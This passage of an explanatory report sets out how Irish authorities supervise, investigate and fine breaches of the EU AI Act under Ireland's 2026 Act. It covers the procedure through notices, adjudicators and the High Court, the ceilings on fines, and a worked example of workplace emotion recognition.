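- the Environmental Protection Agency
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
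- the Ombudsman
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces

Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission are on both lists. *Who is going to regulate AI in Ireland?*, a guide from the consultancy Forvis Mazars, describes the rights bodies as where people can go if they think AI has discriminated against them.

Under Article 77 of the EU AI Act, these bodies can obtain the documentation the Act requires for a high-risk system if they need it for their work. They must tell the market surveillance authority about the request. An equality body investigating a rejected candidate's complaint about a recruitment tool, for instance, could ask how the developer had tested it for bias. Without this power, it might have only the candidate's suspicion as evidence.

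If the documents do not settle the question, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, explaining why it thinks there may have been a breach. Under section 59 of the 2026 Act, the authority considers the request, replies with what it proposes to do, and must organise a test if it has proposed one. Article 77 seems stricter, since it requires the authority to organise testing after a reasoned request. That difference could lead to a court case if an Irish regulator refuses a request.

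The rights bodies cannot fine anyone under the EU AI Act. Their access to this documentation is also of little use for now, because the rules that will require most of it do not apply until December 2027.

### A toy with two regulators

Two authorities supervise some products. For example, if a ride-on toy car uses AI to brake before it hits something and connects wirelessly to a parent's phone, the CCPC covers it as a toy and ComReg covers it as radio equipment. If the braking system counts as high-risk, the rules for high-risk AI inside products will apply to it from August 2028.

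A parent could complain to either regulator or to the AI Office. The Office would make an initial assessment and could send the complaint to one of the regulators, in which case it would have to tell the parent in writing. If ComReg received the complaint, it could pass it to the CCPC, deal with it, or take no further action.

The two regulators could also have a co-operation agreement under section 63, which would let them share information and let one hold back while the other handles the matter. They must publish any such agreement and give copies to the ministers concerned. The CCPC would probably take this case because the fault is in the toy's safety, not its radio.

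The Act does not clearly settle what happens if the two regulators disagree. The Office can bring them together and support a joint investigation, but it has no express power to decide who leads, and the minister cannot direct it on this point. If one regulator ignored the agreement and went ahead, its action would still be valid. A manufacturer therefore could not escape enforcement by pointing to the breach, but it could face two investigations.

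The choice of regulator would also affect the procedure. The CCPC decides on fines under its own amended legislation, while a ComReg case would go to an independent adjudicator.

### Many regulators or one?

The best reason for the distributed model is that an AI system's risks depend heavily on where people use it. Someone who has spent years assessing medical devices will probably understand a faulty diagnostic tool better than a new AI inspector would. Existing regulators also have legal staff, enforcement experience and knowledge of the companies in their sector, and those companies can deal with a regulator they already know.

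The Irish model is less unusual than IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, suggests by calling it unique. The EU AI Act generally favours having product regulators, financial supervisors and data protection authorities supervise the AI systems in their fields, so a country with a central AI agency would normally still need some of them.

Spain was the first member state to set up a dedicated supervision agency, AESIA. It acts as a market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and supports innovation, especially in small firms. An agency like this can build a team of specialists and gives the public one obvious place to complain. But such an agency has to learn about each sector, and Ireland would have needed time to set one up.

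The Irish model's weaknesses are mostly in uses of AI that have no obvious regulator, such as education. The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems used in schools and training, but none of the 15 authorities is an education body, so whichever one supervises these systems will be working outside its usual field. The February draft would have given the Office some supervisory role, which might have helped in such cases.

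Skills are another problem. The EU AI Act requires each competent authority to have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Lynch and Davis suggest that the Office's duty to provide access to expertise may be meant to meet this requirement. Sharing experts makes sense in a small country, since the railway regulator is unlikely to need a full-time machine learning team. But each authority needs someone who knows when to consult the experts and can understand their advice.

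The HSE runs Ireland's public health service, so it may supervise AI that its own hospitals have bought. The EU AI Act requires authorities to be impartial, so the HSE would need to keep the staff who buy AI strictly separate from those who check it.

The model looks sensible for products and finance, where the regulators know the field well. It is weaker for schools, public services and anything that crosses sectors. Giving the Office an express power to assign cases that regulators dispute or that none of them claims would fix part of this without creating a new regulator.

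## How would a breach be investigated and fined, and which rules can be enforced now?

In December 2026, Irish authorities can act against prohibited AI practices and breaches of the transparency rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

For most authorities, a case that could end in a fine passes from an inspector to an independent adjudicator and then to the High Court. No fine takes effect until the court confirms it.

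### From complaint to inspection

A case can start with a complaint under section 61 of the Act that the Oireachtas passed in July. The authority that receives the complaint can dismiss it if it is trivial, vexatious or in bad faith. The section sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right of appeal. Ireland's whistleblowing law protects employees who report a breach.

Inspectors ("authorised officers" in the Act) can enter business premises, using reasonable force if necessary, if they reasonably suspect they will find an AI product or records about it there. They can copy records and demand passwords, and can take material away if they suspect a breach. Inspectors need the occupier's consent or a District Court warrant to enter a home.

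Section 70 also lets officers obtain samples under a cover identity, for example by signing up for an online service as an ordinary customer. Otherwise, a software company that knew it was dealing with an inspector could provide a different version from the one its customers get.

Under section 58, an authority can require a provider to hand over documentation and the data it used to train and test a high-risk system. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, the authority can get source code only if it needs the code to judge whether a high-risk system complies and has already found that documents and testing are not enough. But section 70 lets officers demand "records", which include code and algorithms, without meeting those conditions. A company that wants to protect its code may well challenge the use of section 70 to get it.

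### Orders to stop or fix a breach

Officers can order a company to act long before anyone decides on a fine. The three main notices have different triggers:

| Notice | Trigger | Time to appeal | Effect of an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contravention notice (section 71) | Suspected breach of the main duties for high-risk systems or of the transparency rules | 14 working days, to the District Court | The notice waits until the court confirms it |
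| Prohibition notice (section 72) | Suspected prohibited practice, or a product that presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests | 7 working days, to the District Court | The notice stays in force unless the court suspends it |
| Content-removal notice (section 75) | A serious risk that the officer thinks nothing else can effectively eliminate | 14 working days, to the High Court | The notice stays in force unless the court suspends it |

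A contravention notice can require a company to correct the breach, or to withdraw, recall or destroy the product. A prohibition notice can do much the same and can take effect as soon as the company receives it. A content-removal notice can require a company to take down online material about a dangerous product or to display a warning. If the company does not comply, the officer can have internet companies restrict access.

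### From suspicion to a fine

The procedure for fines is in Part 6 of the 2026 Act:

1. The officer sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance, with the grounds and evidence, and the company can respond. The authority may publish this notice, although nobody has yet made a finding.
2. If the officer still thinks there was a breach, the officer can refer the case with the authority's consent. The AI Office assigns the next available adjudicator on a numbered register, so it cannot choose one to suit the case.
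3. The company has at least 30 working days to make written submissions. The adjudicator can demand evidence, and can hold an oral hearing if there is a factual dispute that written evidence cannot settle.
4. The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether a breach is more likely than not. If so, the adjudicator sets the fine after inviting both sides to comment on the amount.
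5. The authority has 14 working days to adopt a finding of breach. It can decline if it is not satisfied that there was a breach, but it has no power to change the fine or to overturn a finding in the company's favour.
6. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. The court can annul the decision for a serious error, several smaller errors that add up to one, or unfair procedure. It can also substitute its own decision.
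7. If the company does not appeal, the authority must ask the High Court to confirm the decision. The court accepts the adjudicator's findings of fact. It must confirm unless there is an obvious and fundamental error of law or the fine is clearly excessive, in which case it can reduce it.

The periods of 30, 14 and 28 working days add up to more than 14 weeks, not including the time taken by the investigation, any hearing and the court.

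A company that receives notice of an adopted finding commits an offence if it tells anyone about it without the authority's permission, unless the authority has already published the finding. This may cause trouble because the section has no express exception for telling a lawyer, which a company would need to do to appeal.

### Why there is an adjudicator and a court

The likely reason is the Irish Constitution, which reserves the administration of justice to judges but lets other people exercise limited judicial powers outside criminal law. In *Zalewski*, a 2021 case about the Workplace Relations Commission, the Supreme Court held that the Commission's adjudicators administer justice, but their powers are limited enough to be allowed. It struck down a ban on public hearings and objected that witnesses could not give evidence on oath. The 2026 Act provides for public hearings and evidence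 on oath.

The power to impose a fine of tens of millions of euro is harder to describe as limited than the power to make an award to one employee. The system is easier to defend if the investigator and the decision-maker are separate and a judge confirms the result. But these steps also slow it down and give a company with a large legal budget several chances to delay.

The Minister for Enterprise appoints the adjudicators from the Office's nominees, and can reject a nominee only for not meeting the published criteria or for lacking independence. Only the Government can remove an adjudicator, for reasons such as serious misconduct or a major conflict of interest.

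The payment rules are less reassuring. The authority that brings the case pays the adjudicator a flat rate for every working day from assignment to decision. Every adjudicator gets the same rate, so an authority cannot pay more to one who rules in its favour, but the adjudicator earns more the longer the case takes.

### The Central Bank and the consumer regulator

The Central Bank of Ireland and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) do not use these adjudicators.

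Parts 5, 6 and 7 of the 2026 Act, which cover inspections, fines and offences, do not apply to the Central Bank. It instead uses the inquiry and sanctions procedures it already has for financial firms under the Central Bank Act 1942. Part 8 adds the EU AI Act's fines to the penalties the Bank can impose.

At the CCPC, an officer investigates and writes a report, but cannot recommend a fine. At least three members of the Commission then decide whether there was a breach and whether to fine. A member who ordered the investigation cannot take part. An appeal goes to the Circuit Court if the fine is €75,000 or less, and otherwise to the High Court. If nobody appeals, the Circuit Court confirms the decision, whatever the amount.

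The CCPC seems to lack the power to investigate or fine prohibited practices under Part 9. That Part lists the articles of the EU AI Act whose breach the CCPC can investigate and fine, but omits Article 5, which covers prohibited practices. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the same Part sets a maximum fine for them. If a talking toy manipulated young children into dangerous behaviour, the CCPC could probably stop sales with a prohibition notice but could not fine the manufacturer under this Part.

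### How large a fine can be

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three ceilings. For a large company, the maximum is whichever is higher, the fixed amount or the share of worldwide annual turnover:

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Ceiling with €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million | 7% | €140 million |
| Main duties for high-risk systems, and transparency | €15 million | 3% | €60 million |
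| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million | 1% | €20 million |

The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 staff. One with a turnover of €20 million could therefore pay at most €1.4 million for a prohibited practice.

The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms with fewer than 750 staff, but they get the lower figure only for the second and third kinds of breach. A mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million could therefore be fined up to €35 million for a prohibited practice, which is 29% of its turnover. The 2026 Act mentions only the rule for small firms, but the mid-cap rule applies directly as EU law.

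An adjudicator or the CCPC can fine an Irish public body at most €1 million. Fines go to the Exchequer, so a larger fine on a public body would mostly move money within the state. Still, €1 million is a weak deterrent for a body as large as the Health Service Executive.

### Criminal offences

Using a prohibited AI system is not in itself a crime under the 2026 Act. The offences are mostly about obstructing the people who enforce it, and only a criminal court can convict. Section 121 sets three levels of penalty:

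- Up to €250,000 and five years in prison for offences such as obstructing an officer, giving an adjudicator false information or ignoring a content-removal notice.
- Up to €50,000 and five years for failing to comply with an adjudicator's direction or breaching the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules.
- Up to €5,000 and six months for refusing access to data or source code under section 58, or ignoring a contravention or prohibition notice.

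The third level looks too low for a large company. A firm that ignores an order to stop using a prohibited system faces a maximum criminal fine of €5,000, but the authority can also ask the High Court for an order, which is much more serious to defy.

Directors and managers can be personally guilty if they agreed to the company's offence or wilfully neglected their duties. It is a defence to have made all reasonable efforts to comply.

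### An employer that reads its staff's emotions

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion runs a call centre in Cork. Its software analyses employees' voices and gives managers a score for how stressed or irritated each person sounds.

Article 5 prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, general stress monitoring does not count as a safety reason, even if the company argues that the scores protect staff from burnout.

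The Workplace Relations Commission, one of the authorities that the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment added in 2026, would almost certainly take the case.

An employee complains, and the Commission sends an officer to the call centre. The officer copies the scores and the instructions to managers, then serves a prohibition notice. The officer could not serve a contravention notice, because section 71 does not cover Article 5. Most of the orders listed in section 72 are meant to keep a product off the market, which is of little use against an employer that already has it. The officer would probably use a broader power in the same section to direct measures that remedy the breach, and order the company to switch off the software. The company has seven working days to appeal.

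The officer also starts the procedure for a fine, and the case goes to an adjudicator. Seven per cent of €2 billion is €140 million, which is more than the fixed €35 million, so the maximum fine is €140 million. The actual fine would depend on factors such as how long the practice lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated. A company that switched the software off at once could expect to pay far less than the maximum.

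The Irish authority might have no power over the software's supplier. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office is the only authority for most systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as AI in regulated products. Where the Commission's AI Office has sole authority, the Irish authority could still pursue the employer but would have to ask the European Commission to look at the supplier. It must send the request through the AI Office of Ireland, the single point of contact, and the European Commission has four months to say whether it will act.

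If the same company instead used AI to rank job applications, the system would be high-risk but lawful. The maximum fine for breaching the duties on users of such systems would be €60 million, because 3% of the company's turnover is more than the fixed €15 million. Those duties do not apply yet, so for now a rejected candidate would have to rely on equality or data protection law. If the system also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, the prohibition would apply, because the European Commission's guidelines treat recruitment as part of the workplace.

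### What applies in December 2026

The European Union adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. Its preamble gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for postponing those rules.

| Rules | Start date | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
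| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four months later |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
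| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | One year later |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start can stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same model. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems they use comply. A company therefore has some incentive to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 and then not change it, although software that never changes will soon be out of date.

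Because of the postponement, parts of the Irish procedure have little use for now. Of the articles that can lead to a contravention notice, only Article 50, on transparency, applies now. Access to training data and source code under section 58 is also mainly for checking compliance with rules that do not yet apply. The Central Bank's role is limited to high-risk systems in finance, so it has almost nothing to enforce yet. But officers can already use a prohibition notice against an AI product that presents a risk, whether or not the high-risk rules apply to it.

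The duty to support staff's understanding of AI has applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus weakened it. Article 99 sets no specific fine for ignoring it, and the Irish procedure covers only breaches that Article 99 lists.

### Which authorities can seek fines so far

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the 2026 Act into operation on 31 July, except for the entries for Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission in section 78's list of authorities that can refer cases to an adjudicator. Both bodies can inspect and serve notices, but they need a further commencement order before they can seek fines under the Act.

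This matters most for the new ban on AI-generated intimate images. Coimisiún na Meán regulates online media, so it is the Irish authority most likely to handle an app that "undresses" people in photographs. Without that further order, it could try to stop the app but could not seek a fine, which can reach €35 million or more.

The AI Office may also become a market surveillance authority. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) reported an intention to designate it as one by statutory instrument. That would meet the EU's requirement for a single point of contact, but the Office still could not refer cases for fines, because it is not among the authorities that section 78 names for this.

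It is unclear whether the minister has appointed any adjudicators or whether an Irish authority has opened a case under the EU AI Act. Authorities do not have to publish notices of suspected non-compliance, so an investigation could be under way without the public knowing. A confirmed fine by early December 2026 would be very unlikely, because the procedure had existed for only 18 weeks by then and the minister had to set criteria for adjudicators before the Office could nominate any.
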